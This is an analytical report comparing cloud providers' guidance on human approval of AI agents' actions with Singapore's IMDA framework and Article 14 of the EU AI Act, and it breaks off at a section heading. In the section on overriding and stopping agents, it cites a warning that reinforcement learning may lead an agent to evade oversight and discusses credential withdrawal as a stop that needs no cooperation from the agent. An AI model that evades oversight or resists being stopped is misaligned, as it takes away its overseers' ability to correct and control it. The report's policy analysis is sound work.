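A cloud provider that charges for each action has a reason to want fewer pauses for human review. Microsoft's Copilot Studio charges about $0.05 for each agent action, including tool calls, according to Redress Compliance's *Agent 365 licensing guide*. Redress sells advice on software licences, so it benefits when the costs look worth managing. At that price, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day brings in $50 a day. If every action had to wait for a reviewer who could handle only 400 a day, the agent would bring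 in $20.

Not all of Microsoft's prices work this way. Redress says there is no charge for these actions when an employee with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence runs an internal agent under their own identity. Agent 365 has a fixed price per user, so Microsoft earns the same from it however often the agent acts. However, Microsoft says there are no charges based on consumption "yet".

AWS's incentives depend on how the customer hosts the agent. With pay-as-you-go hosting, AWS doesn't charge for processor time while an agent waits, including for a person. It can still charge for memory, though the newer version of the service releases memory that has been idle for two minutes. AWS therefore earns almost nothing from a pause.

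Customers can instead host agents on rented virtual servers, which AWS charges for until somebody stops them. A server in one of its examples costs about 32 cents an hour, including AWS's management fee. If a request waited 16 hours for a reviewer to return in the morning, AWS would earn about $5 more. It might also earn more when a reviewer refuses a request, because the agent has to plan again, and planning uses the model.

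The guidance shows little sign of the companies' interest in increasing usage. AWS does warn that uniform oversight can slow "every routine action to a crawl", which suits a company that charges by use, but customers don't want slow agents either. AWS's security practice also requires a reviewer for every low-risk write, which runs against its interest in usage.

### Who wrote the guidance

AWS staff wrote the Agentic AI Lens, and the nine documents it acknowledges also come from AWS. Six of the 30 contributors have "security" in their job titles. None of the 30 has a title that mentions law, ethics or human factors (the study of how people work with machines), although the lens gives advice on reviewers' fatigue and attention.

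Microsoft names no authors for its governance article, while Google Cloud names a technical writer as the author of its pattern guide and credits other contributors. Neither company mentions consulting outsiders before publication. Microsoft's page has an "Edit" link, the usual way for readers of its documentation to suggest changes. Engineers can use it to correct a mistake, but few tenants or patients will.

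The CMA, a public body, invited responses to its proposed decision on Microsoft and published them, including an anonymous one of 38 pages, according to its consultation page. Outsiders can see who objected to what and judge whether the final decision addresses the objections. By contrast, readers of AWS's published lens can't tell whether a customer or a rival criticised a draft.

The companies' own employees write the guidance, which could explain most of the product names without any plan to advertise. A solutions architect who works with AWS every day will think of Step Functions when a customer asks how to pause an agent. The same experience makes employees' advice detailed and practical, but gives them little reason to ask whether a customer would be better off with another company's product.

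### Advice that costs the companies money

Some of the guidance goes against the companies' short-term interests. Google Cloud says that it can be cheaper not to use an agent for predictable work, or for anything a single model call can handle, such as summarising a document, translating text or sorting customer feedback. It advises beginners to start with one agent, and it describes the swarm pattern, in which many agents confer, as the most complex and costly way to arrange several agents. A swarm makes many model calls, so Google would earn a lot from customers who used one unnecessarily.

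AWS's advice to add autonomy only when a task needs it has a similar effect. Its example of a simple alternative is a document processor that follows mostly fixed steps and uses a model for a few decisions. Such a system would use the model less than an agent that plans every step itself, and people would have less to supervise. AWS also doesn't charge for the step in which a shopping agent asks the buyer to approve a purchase.

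This advice may still serve the companies in the long run. A customer whose agent runs up a huge bill or pays the wrong people may give up on agents altogether, and a public failure could frighten off other customers. But even if the advice is self-interested, customers benefit from it too.

A rough way to separate the shared interests from the private ones is to ask whether the advice would also help a competing cloud's customer. If it would, it does more than promote the provider's own products.

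| Advice | Useful on a competitor's cloud? | What the company that wrote it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sort actions by risk (AWS) | Yes | Little directly |
| Enforce the rules outside the model (AWS) | Yes | Traffic through AgentCore's gateway |
| Keep one inventory of all agents (Microsoft) | Yes | Demand for the paid import feature |
| Use Agent 365's registry where available (Microsoft) | Only for customers who also use Microsoft | Customers' records in its own system |
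| Treat Kiro's modes as an example of tiered oversight (AWS) | No | Publicity for Kiro |
| Avoid agents where simpler software is enough (Google) | Yes | Less income at first, perhaps more trust |

Most of the substance passes this test, and the parts that fail are mainly about which product to use. That is a reason to take the design advice seriously but be sceptical of the product recommendations. However, the test can't show what the guidance leaves out, and it considers only customers.

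### People who are not customers

Agents also affect people who don't buy the cloud service, such as job applicants, patients and tenants. These people can't take their business elsewhere, and they seldom have any part in approving what the agent does.

Microsoft does more for outsiders. It tells organisations to disclose in an agent's interface that it uses AI, and to check that agents treat all groups of users fairly. But a rejected job applicant may never see the interface and may not count as a user. The compliance officer in Google's patient-records example protects patients from a leak, but the patients have no say in whether researchers should have the data.

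The customer's own interest often protects these people fairly well. If the repair agent sends a plumber to the wrong flat, the tenant complains and the housing organisation has to pay for another visit, so it soon has a reason to fix the agent.

That protection is much weaker when the customer never learns of the mistake. If a recruitment agent rejects a good applicant, the employer hires somebody else and may be satisfied. The applicant probably won't find out about the mistake either. Such an error is unlikely to become a public failure that hurts the cloud provider's sales, so neither the provider nor the employer has much commercial reason to prevent it.

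AWS's approval rules could easily miss this case. Suppose the agent scores 500 applications and shows a manager the 20 it scored highest. The security practice requires the stricter kind of approval for sending the rejection emails, because they are external communications. But a low score is only a number in a database that somebody could change back, so a builder following the reliability practice might let the agent assign scores without review. The manager would then approve 480 rejection emails without having looked at the applications.

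AWS tells builders to classify actions by their impact, but it doesn't specify whose interests count. Builders will probably think first of the impact on their employer.

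## The case for public rules and for the deploying organisation's authority

A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI recruitment agent has no contract with the cloud provider and had no say in how people would supervise the agent. Two views would deny the provider the final decision on that supervision. One is that public bodies should set the rules, because they are accountable to applicants as well as employers. The other is that the employer should decide, because it authorises the agent's actions and has to deal with the results.

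### Rules for people outside the contract

The argument for public rules is more about legitimacy than expertise. AWS may know more about approval gates than any regulator, but an applicant can't vote out AWS's architects or appeal their advice. Legislatures also make bad rules, but people subject to them have recognised ways to object and get them changed.

The EU AI Act shows what public rules can add. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe its overall aim as protecting fundamental rights and safety while supporting innovation. The Act classes a range of AI uses in employment as high-risk. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, an employer will have to tell applicants that it uses such a system and explain the system's role in decisions that significantly affect them. Applicants can also complain to a national authority. The cloud providers' guidance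 offers outsiders little beyond Microsoft's advice that an agent's interface should disclose the use of AI.

Gardhouse and colleagues, two policy researchers and a law professor, think the Act as it stands suits agents poorly, including in its article on human oversight, and leaves too much to companies. Developers usually assess their own systems, and they also decide whether a system is high-risk, which can be hard to judge. In a 2023 study they cite, from before the Act was final, experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. A company classifying its own product also has a reason to choose the category with fewer duties.

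Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a "many-hands problem", in which several companies shape what an agent does but none of them sees the whole or answers for it. If the housing organisation's repair agent wrongly cancels a visit, the model developer, the cloud provider, the builder and the maker of the booking tool may each hold part of the explanation. The Act often gives the makers of outside tools no defined role and relies mainly on contracts to get them to share information. The tenant isn't a party to those contracts. As a start, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body should pool the information that companies are already required to report.

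Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), including Kolt, say in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that platforms' terms of service currently decide whether websites may block agents that act for their users. They want the question "debated publicly before it is locked in privately". Platforms could also settle the question of human oversight before the public debates it. If thousands of firms build agents without approval gates because the platform didn't supply them, a later law requiring gates would be expensive to follow, and those firms would probably oppose it.

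Trade unions and consumer groups are trying to influence the rules by taking part in the committee that writes Europe's AI standards. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) attended the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, as did the consumer group ANEC and several non-profit organisations. About 200 people registered, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). People in member countries can also comment on a draft standard at the public enquiry stage without belonging to a standards body. AWS's lens shows no sign of a comparable step.

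But it's unclear how much influence the groups that attended had, because the newsletter doesn't report whether they changed any draft, and unfinished projects are confidential. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that companies supply most of the committee's members.

### Whether public bodies can keep up

The usual objection is that public bodies are too slow and have too few experts to govern agents, and there is good evidence for this. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before companies widely used agents of this kind, and the duties for high-risk systems will start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. ETUC reported that Commission officials at the Copenhagen meeting blamed the delays to the standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

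The AI Office had 125 employees in six units in late 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues compare it with METR, a private organisation whose 30 employees work almost entirely on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models. Pay is part of the problem. The AI Office pays senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000 a year, while METR pays its technical staff between $200,000 and $340,000, and leading AI companies often pay more. The office also has no clear source of computing power for testing models. It could rent some from commercial cloud providers, but the tests may involve sensitive data, and renting would make the office dependent on companies whose models it may have to investigate.

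Governments can choose to pay more. The UK's AI Security Institute, also a public body, pays between $126,000 and $175,000 for similar roles and has priority access to national supercomputers. So the shortage isn't inevitable, though the UK's example won't help the AI Office this year.

A better reply is that some rules don't need to change quickly. A rejected applicant still needs an explanation when agents switch to a new protocol. A law could require someone with the power to reverse a rejection to review it, and leave cloud providers to work out how the software should pause for that review. Regulators wouldn't have to design the approval gate, but they would still need enough expertise to tell a working one from a sham.

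### Wang's case for the deployer

Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the deployer should make the final decision on an agent's important actions. Wang works for Ond Holdings, a Toronto company. The rival position in the paper gives the most authority to the "provider", meaning the developer of an advanced AI model, such as Anthropic, not a cloud provider.

In one of Wang's examples, an agent is about to send documents to an outside law firm. The model's developer can refuse plainly unsafe requests, but it can't tell whether the client has approved this firm for this matter, or whether the receiving account is corporate or personal. The client can find out, but the developer can't learn these facts by testing its model, however thorough the tests.

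Wang rates the two positions on six criteria:

| Criterion | Question | Model developer decides | Deployer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does whoever decides also bear the consequences? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can they distinguish actions that look alike but matter differently? | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Does the arrangement work across several platforms? | Weak | Strong |
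| Evidentiary closure | Does it leave a record that stands up to later scrutiny? | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Can they spot dangerous new capabilities early? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does it avoid giving a few companies more power? | Weak | Strong |

Wang would let developers decide whether to release a model, because they see dangerous capabilities first. Deployers would decide whether a particular action goes ahead. If an action raised both kinds of risk, developers and deployers would have to agree.

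The ratings are Wang's own judgments, not measurements. Portability and lasting records are also the main selling points of the system Wang recommends, so the choice of criteria favours that system. The opposing position may have few defenders. Wang attributes it to Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the policies Wang cites concern testing and releasing models, not approving a customer's file transfers.

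Cloud providers don't claim that right either. AWS tells builders to choose their own tiers and reviewers. But a cloud provider decides whether its platform pauses by default, what an approval request contains and the form of the record. Wang's argument about local knowledge applies to those decisions too, since AWS knows no more about the law firm than Anthropic does.

Another weakness of the principle that whoever bears the consequences should decide is that it gives the rejected applicant no say, even though the applicant bears consequences too. This is because Wang mainly counts the legal, operational, commercial and reputational consequences for the organisation.

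### What five jurisdictions say

Wang also looks for support in the public frameworks of five jurisdictions. The EU leans towards the companies that supply AI, because their duties shape how a system can be overseen, but its AI Act lets deployers organise their own staff and resources for oversight. NIST's risk framework leaves organisations to set their own risk tolerance. Singapore holds organisations accountable for the agents they deploy, and Japan addresses its guidelines to businesses that use AI. Canada is in between, with a code for both developers and managers of advanced systems. Wang concludes that governments are spreading responsibility among several parties instead of giving model developers exclusive control.

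That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't establish that deployers should have the final say. The US, Singaporean and Canadian documents and Japan's guidelines for business are all voluntary, and advice to organisations that use AI naturally focuses on what those organisations should do. A government can also hold a deployer responsible without giving it the final say, just as it holds drivers responsible for their cars without letting them set the speed limit.

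### Approval records that move between platforms

To put the deployer in charge, Wang recommends a design called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions (PCAA). Platforms normally keep their own records of what an agent did, each in its own format. PCAA instead attaches a certificate to each action, which the deployer can read and keep whichever platform ran the agent. It has five checkpoints, which in the law firm example would work roughly like this:

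1. The system checks whether the client's policy allows the agent to send such documents at all.
2. It opens a record for this transfer.
3. It notes the assumptions behind the decision, for example that the account belongs to the firm.
4. It records who approved the transfer, and whether the platform really held the documents until then.
5. It adds what happened in the end.

The fourth checkpoint would be especially useful, because the platforms' own records may not prove that anybody could have stopped the action.

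PCAA would also let the housing organisation keep its approval records if it moved its repair agent to another cloud. It wouldn't make the permissions and booking limit easier to move, because PCAA works alongside a platform's own enforcement rather than replacing it.

Wang warns that being closer to the implementation of PCAA than to most alternatives may bias the analysis. The paper contains no trial of the design, and PCAA isn't yet a widely used term. Wang also says the case for a portable record would be much weaker if one platform's own records proved good enough for audits across all the systems a company uses.

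### Singapore's guide for deployers

Singapore's government has published guidance on AI agents of a kind that a deployer might otherwise get only from a cloud provider. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), announced the first version on 22 January. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) replaced it with version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated the new version on 5 June. So a public body can revise its advice on agents within four months, at least when the advice isn't law.

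IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that build their own agents or use someone else's. It asks them to limit what an agent can reach, make particular people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and prepare its users. On approval, IMDA recommends a checkpoint before four kinds of action:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare.
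- Irreversible actions, such as making payments, sending communications or permanently deleting data.
- Unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Actions that the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Much of this resembles AWS's advice, but IMDA is more specific about reviewers. It says they need to know the subject well enough to judge the agent's work, and suggests they could be required to justify high-risk decisions in writing. The May version added advice to track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A low refusal rate can be a sign of rubber-stamping, though it could also mean the agent seldom makes mistakes. IMDA suggests refusing the action by default if no supervisor is available.

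One of IMDA's case studies shows how a deployer can use what it knows about its own work. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's work on another 30%. The agent doesn't touch the riskiest 10%, which include security changes, whereas AWS's tiers would let an agent make such changes with approval. Dayos's sorting is open to question, because it puts access requests in the lowest tier and permission changes in the highest, even though granting access often means changing somebody's permissions.

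The framework is voluntary. IMDA says deployers remain accountable for their agents but sets no penalties for ignoring its advice. The framework is also not fully independent of the cloud providers. IMDA thanks AWS, Google and Microsoft for their help, and its reading list includes AWS's scoping matrix and Microsoft's governance article.

Singapore's framework does somewhat more than the cloud providers' guidance for people affected by AI agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that people who interact with an agent should know its limits and be able to reach a human. An applicant who never deals with the agent directly could still miss out on these protections.

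Singapore may adopt stronger rules. In October its government was studying tougher safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). Meanwhile, its existing guidelines apply to agents, Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. In November the government was still working on safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

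### Deployers that can't inspect their platform

Most deployers can't inspect the platform they rent, so they would struggle to exercise the authority that Wang would give them. The housing organisation can read AWS's documentation, but it can't examine the policy engine's code or see every change that AWS makes. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that deployers may have duties without the information or technical means to carry them out.

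Wang replies that poor visibility is a reason for suppliers to disclose more, not for deployers to give up their authority to decide. That is reasonable, but a small customer can't make AWS disclose anything. Wang accepts that public policy may have to impose duties on model developers, and the same reasoning would apply to cloud providers. The case for the deployer's authority therefore depends partly on public rules.

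IMDA suggests that deployers ask suppliers what an agent can do and how it handles data, check that it logs its tool calls, and settle each side's obligations in the contract. If the answers are poor, it suggests looking for an alternative or giving the agent less access. A large bank can negotiate over all of this. The housing organisation probably can't, but it can refuse to connect the agent to tenants' medical details. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, similarly confines agents built into outside software to that software by default, so they can't act across the company's other systems.

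A deployer can also test a platform without seeing inside it. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA advises organisations to attempt forbidden actions and check that the restrictions hold. The housing organisation could test its booking limit this way.

In October IMDA released a starter kit for such testing, which covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms, which could help deployers without their own specialists (AsiaOne, 2026, *No single safeguard is sufficient*). Deployers would need to repeat the tests, however, because a platform that blocks a forbidden booking today might allow it after the cloud provider's next update.

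## How the guidance compares with Article 14 of the EU AI Act

AWS mainly sorts an agent's actions by what they do, such as reading data or making a payment. The EU AI Act sorts whole AI systems by what people use them for. An agent that makes payments all day may therefore need constant approval under AWS's guidance but no human oversight under the Act. An agent that only reads job applications may need human oversight under the Act but little or no approval under AWS's guidance.

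### Which agents are high-risk

Article 14, which covers human oversight, applies only to high-risk AI systems. The Act has no separate category for agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that neither the Act nor the draft standards for it define the term, so the ordinary rules for AI systems apply.

A system is high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, as some medical devices do, or if it is a safety component of such a product. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is among the uses listed in Annex III. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, these uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

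Nannini and colleagues apply these rules to common kinds of agent. An agent that screens and ranks job applicants is high-risk. A customer service agent that pays refunds usually isn't, though the Act's transparency rules apply to it. A finance agent that pays invoices becomes high-risk if it also assesses people's creditworthiness. The housing organisation's repair agent is probably not high-risk, because booking a plumber doesn't decide whether anyone gets a home or a benefit.

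Article 14 may never apply to many of the payments and deletions for which AWS recommends the strictest approval. For agents that carry out these actions, the cloud providers' guidance could remain the most detailed advice on approval long after the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect.

Some systems in the Annex III areas aren't classed as high-risk because they do only a narrow or preparatory task. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, gives the example of software that organises CVs into a searchable database. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, so an agent that scores applicants is unlikely to qualify. A company that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system, but as of this year it no longer has to publish those reasons.

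### Why an approval gate doesn't change the classification

Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a high-risk agent remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to a passage quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a human reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from being high-risk, so providing it can't exempt a system from those duties.

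Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, says a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even when a person makes the final decision. This makes sense because a manager who chooses from the tool's shortlist has little influence over who was left off it.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in three documents on 19 May 2026. The guidelines had been due on 2 February. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to Arendt, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The final version won't be binding, though regulators are likely to use it.

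### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties were postponed partly because the European standards meant to spell out the requirements weren't ready, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

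If a company lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. CMS calls this "a strategically valuable opportunity" to gain time. A software firm could launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 and keep selling it without the oversight that Article 14 requires. But agents seldom stay the same for long. Replacing the underlying AI model or adding a tool might count as a design change and end the exemption, and a cloud provider could force such a change on its customers by retiring an old model.

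Builders who want to prepare for Article 14 can use the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, instead of relying on the cloud providers. It has more than 30 pages on the article. However, Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published nothing specifically about agents.

### Article 14 clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* has five paragraphs, which the Omnibus left unchanged. They mostly regulate system design, so they apply to the provider under the AI Act. The table compares each one with the nearest practices in AWS's Agentic AI Lens, Microsoft's governance article, and Google Cloud's pattern guide and reference architecture. A "match" means that a builder who followed the advice would do most of what the clause requires.

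| Article 14 | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(1)** People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Partial match: review of selected actions, plus monitoring | Partial match: central monitoring of all agents | Partial match: a checkpoint where the builder adds one |
| **(2)** Oversight aims to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Gap: considers impact, but not on whom | Partial match: a check that agents treat groups fairly | Partial match: checkpoints for safety-critical work |
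| **(3)** Measures suit the risk; the AI Act provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | Partial match: tiers of risk, but no instructions for a separate deployer | Partial match: clear ownership, but no tiers for actions | Partial match: checkpoints for high-stakes work |
| **(4)(a)** Overseers understand the system's abilities and limits, and can spot anomalies | Match: anomaly detection and trends in test results | Partial match: monitoring of activity | Partial match: logs and traces |
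| **(4)(b)** Overseers stay aware of automation bias | Match: limits on workload, warnings and checks for fatigue | Gap | Gap |
| **(4)(c)** Overseers interpret the output correctly | Match: reasoning, data sources and explained confidence scores | Gap | Partial match: a specialist inspects finished work |
| **(4)(d)** Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output | Partial match: refusal of actions that reach a reviewer | Partial match: disabling the agent | Partial match: override by supervisors, with no method |
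| **(4)(e)** Overseers can stop the system in a safe state | Partial match: withdrawal of credentials; the builder must work out the safe state | Partial match: a shutdown plan and drills | Partial match: a pause, with no method |
| **(5)** Two people separately confirm a remote biometric identification | Partial match: several reviewers, as an option | Gap | Gap |

Microsoft's gaps are partly due to the choice of document, since its governance article doesn't cover the design of individual agents.

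Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", a word it doesn't define, and that the oversight measures suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. For some systems, a person who watches the results and can step in might be enough. Article 14 requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification. AWS's tiers are also proportionate, and neither AWS nor the Act calls for a person to approve everything.

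AWS's advice falls furthest short of Article 14's second paragraph, under which the purpose of oversight is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The signals AWS tells builders to watch, such as the time of day, are good for catching a stolen login or a runaway program, but none would reveal that an agent gives lower scores to older applicants.

The third paragraph covers cases where one organisation designs the agent and another uses it. The designer then has to work out which oversight measures the user should carry out. For example, a software firm selling a recruitment agent might specify that a trained recruiter must check a sample of rejected applications every week. AWS's security practice covers the design of the approval process but not what a builder should tell a customer whose staff will do the reviewing.

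### Informing the reviewer

AWS's guidance comes closest to the Act on the information that reviewers need. Its advice is often more specific than the law. Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, so a builder could argue that a warning in the manual is enough. AWS also advises builders to limit reviewers' workload and check their response times for signs of fatigue.

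AWS is less careful about what its approval records prove. It says that logging each decision with the reviewer's name and the time will "produce an auditable record that satisfies compliance requirements". Such a record isn't enough under Article 14, because it might show that a recruiter approved a ranking at 4.52 p.m. without showing that the recruiter understood the scores or knew which kinds of CV the agent handles badly.

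That second kind of knowledge may be hard to get. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the builder needs detailed information about the underlying model to explain an agent's limits, and they don't think the Act requires model developers to disclose enough of it. A builder could therefore follow all of AWS's advice on review screens and still have little to tell reviewers about the model's weaknesses.

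### Overriding and stopping an agent

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's override and stop requirements can work for agents. They argue that Article 14 naively assumes a person can follow what an agent is doing in real time and halt or reverse it. Someone has to specify the triggers for an emergency shutdown in advance, which is difficult when an agent works in new situations. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

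The objection about rollback is strong because nobody can unsend a rejection email. An override is useful only before the agent sends it. AWS and Singapore's IMDA both recommend approval before irreversible actions, and this is probably the best answer. It gives the reviewer time to understand the action, however fast the agent works.

The objection about triggers is weaker because it applies only to automatic shutdowns. Article 14 also lets a person stop the system with a button, and that person can react to something nobody predicted, though they may not notice it in time. AWS deals with this by combining automatic quarantine for unusual behaviour with a manual override.

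AWS also stops an agent by withdrawing its credentials, which doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, may lead an agent to evade oversight. A stop request that such an agent had to carry out itself would be much less reliable than withdrawing its credentials.

Withdrawing credentials doesn't guarantee the "safe state" that the Act requires. Suppose an employer cuts off its recruitment agent after the agent has rejected 200 of 480 applicants. The agent can do no more harm, but some of the 200 rejections may be wrong, and the other 280 applicants are still waiting. To meet the requirement, the employer would need a plan for both groups, such as a message to the first and a manual review for the second.

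### The two-person rule

Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

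AWS recommends several reviewers for critical operations, but its security practice lets builders choose a single reviewer even for higher-risk ones. AWS's rules also cover only the agent's own actions. If a stadium's agent matches a face to a list of banned supporters, AWS's baseline lets it proceed because it has only read data. A guard might then remove the supporter, and no rule about the agent's actions would have required a second opinion. The Act's rule would require one because it applies to what the stadium's staff do with the result.

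### One recruitment agent under each scheme

The same difference matters for the recruitment agent that scores 500 applications, shows a manager the top 20 and, once the manager has agreed, emails rejections to the other 480. AWS's security baseline would apply as follows:

1. The agent reads the applications. This is a read-only operation, so it goes ahead without approval.
2. It scores and ranks the applicants. If the ranking only appears on the manager's screen, the agent still hasn't changed any data, so it needs no approval. If it saves the scores in a database, that is a write, and even a low-risk write needs one reviewer.
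3. It sends the rejections. These are external communications, so they need the stricter kind of approval.

Whether anyone reviews the ranking therefore depends on a technical detail, whether the agent saves it. The agent is certain to pause only when it reaches the emails, after the ranking has already determined who has a chance of an interview.

The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use because it can affect somebody's working life. The Act therefore treats the agent as high-risk even before it reads any applications, and the manager's choice of 20 people doesn't change that.

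For this agent, the Act is stricter than AWS's baseline on the ranking but less strict on the rejection emails. Under Article 14, the employer's recruiters would need to know the agent's limits, for example that it underrates people with career breaks. They would have to be able to see why an applicant came 300th, move that person up the list, or ignore the ranking. The clause on automation bias is especially relevant because it applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision. But Article 14 wouldn't require anyone to approve each rejection email.

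It is unclear how much checking would be enough, and Article 14 gives no sample size. If a recruiter spent three minutes on each of the 480 rejected applications, the review would take 24 hours and remove much of the reason for using the agent. Checking one in ten would take about two and a half hours and might reveal a pattern of bad rankings, but it would miss most individual mistakes.

The employer must inform applicants and may also have duties under the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions, which Nannini and colleagues say can apply to recruitment agents.

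Under Microsoft's governance article, the employer would make someone accountable for approving the agent's deployment, check that the agent treats groups fairly, and disclose the use of AI. These steps address the risk of discrimination better than AWS's baseline does, but none of them sends a doubtful ranking to a person.

Google's much shorter advice might produce the best result. Google suggests a human checkpoint for high-stakes or subjective decisions, and choosing whom to interview is both. A builder who took this seriously would have a recruiter examine the ranking before the agent rejected anybody. But the advice is so general that another builder could decide the manager's look at the top 20 already counts as the checkpoint.

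An employer can follow AWS's advice and still comply with Article 14. AWS's levels are only a baseline, and the builder can add a fixed rule requiring review of any operation that ranks people. AWS's advice to show reviewers the agent's reasoning and sources would then help the recruiter do the job Article 14 describes. But the builder would have to know that the ranking was the dangerous step, because the baseline doesn't identify it.

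### Who has to provide the oversight

Article 16 of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to ensure that the system meets the requirements, including those in Article 14. An employer that builds its own recruitment agent may well be the provider under the Act.

CMS illustrates this with Microsoft's products. If a recruiter uses Copilot to translate or summarise CVs but assesses the candidates personally, the employer is only a deployer. If its recruitment team uses Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores and ranks candidates, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. Data Protection Report also lists building an agent to sift CVs among the steps that can make an organisation a provider, along with putting its own brand on somebody else's high-risk system.

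A recruiter who builds an agent in an afternoon without writing code might not realize that, once the Act's duties begin, this could make the employer responsible for designing the agent's oversight. Copilot Studio wouldn't necessarily help, since its workflows run without the user's approval by default.

Article 25 sets out what companies further up the supply chain must do for the employer. When a customer turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the original supplier is no longer the AI Act provider of that system but must cooperate with the customer. The Omnibus made this duty more specific. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original supplier must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant. This could supply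 some of the information that Gardhouse and colleagues say is missing.

The supplier can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that built a recruitment agent anyway would have the duties of an AI Act provider but no right to the supplier's help.

Article 25 also requires companies that supply tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the system's AI Act provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose AI model.

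### Where a cloud provider falls

A cloud provider's legal position depends on what it sells and how it markets its products. AWS's policy engine and gateway look like components or services under Article 25, so AWS would need a written agreement with an employer that used them in a recruitment agent. AWS wouldn't have to ensure that the employer's reviewers could override the agent's ranking. The Act doesn't set the exact terms of the agreement, and a small employer may have to accept AWS's standard terms.

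A company that supplies a ready-made system for building agents, such as Copilot Studio, has more reason for concern. The draft guidelines create what DLA Piper (2026) calls a presumption that broadly marketed, multi-purpose AI systems have high-risk purposes. The company can avoid this presumption only by excluding those uses clearly and consistently in all its documents. Many companies advertise such systems for recruitment and human resources, and a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough to exclude those uses.

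If the final guidelines keep this rule, cloud providers will have to choose how to present their products. A company that wants recruitment customers may have to accept the duties of an AI Act provider for the system it sells, including Article 14. A company that excludes recruitment in all its materials, including advertising, can avoid those duties and the duty to cooperate with customers who ignore the exclusion. The exclusion would at least clearly warn customers, but it would do little for applicants if employers built recruitment agents anyway.

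### Whether deployers must use the oversight designed for them

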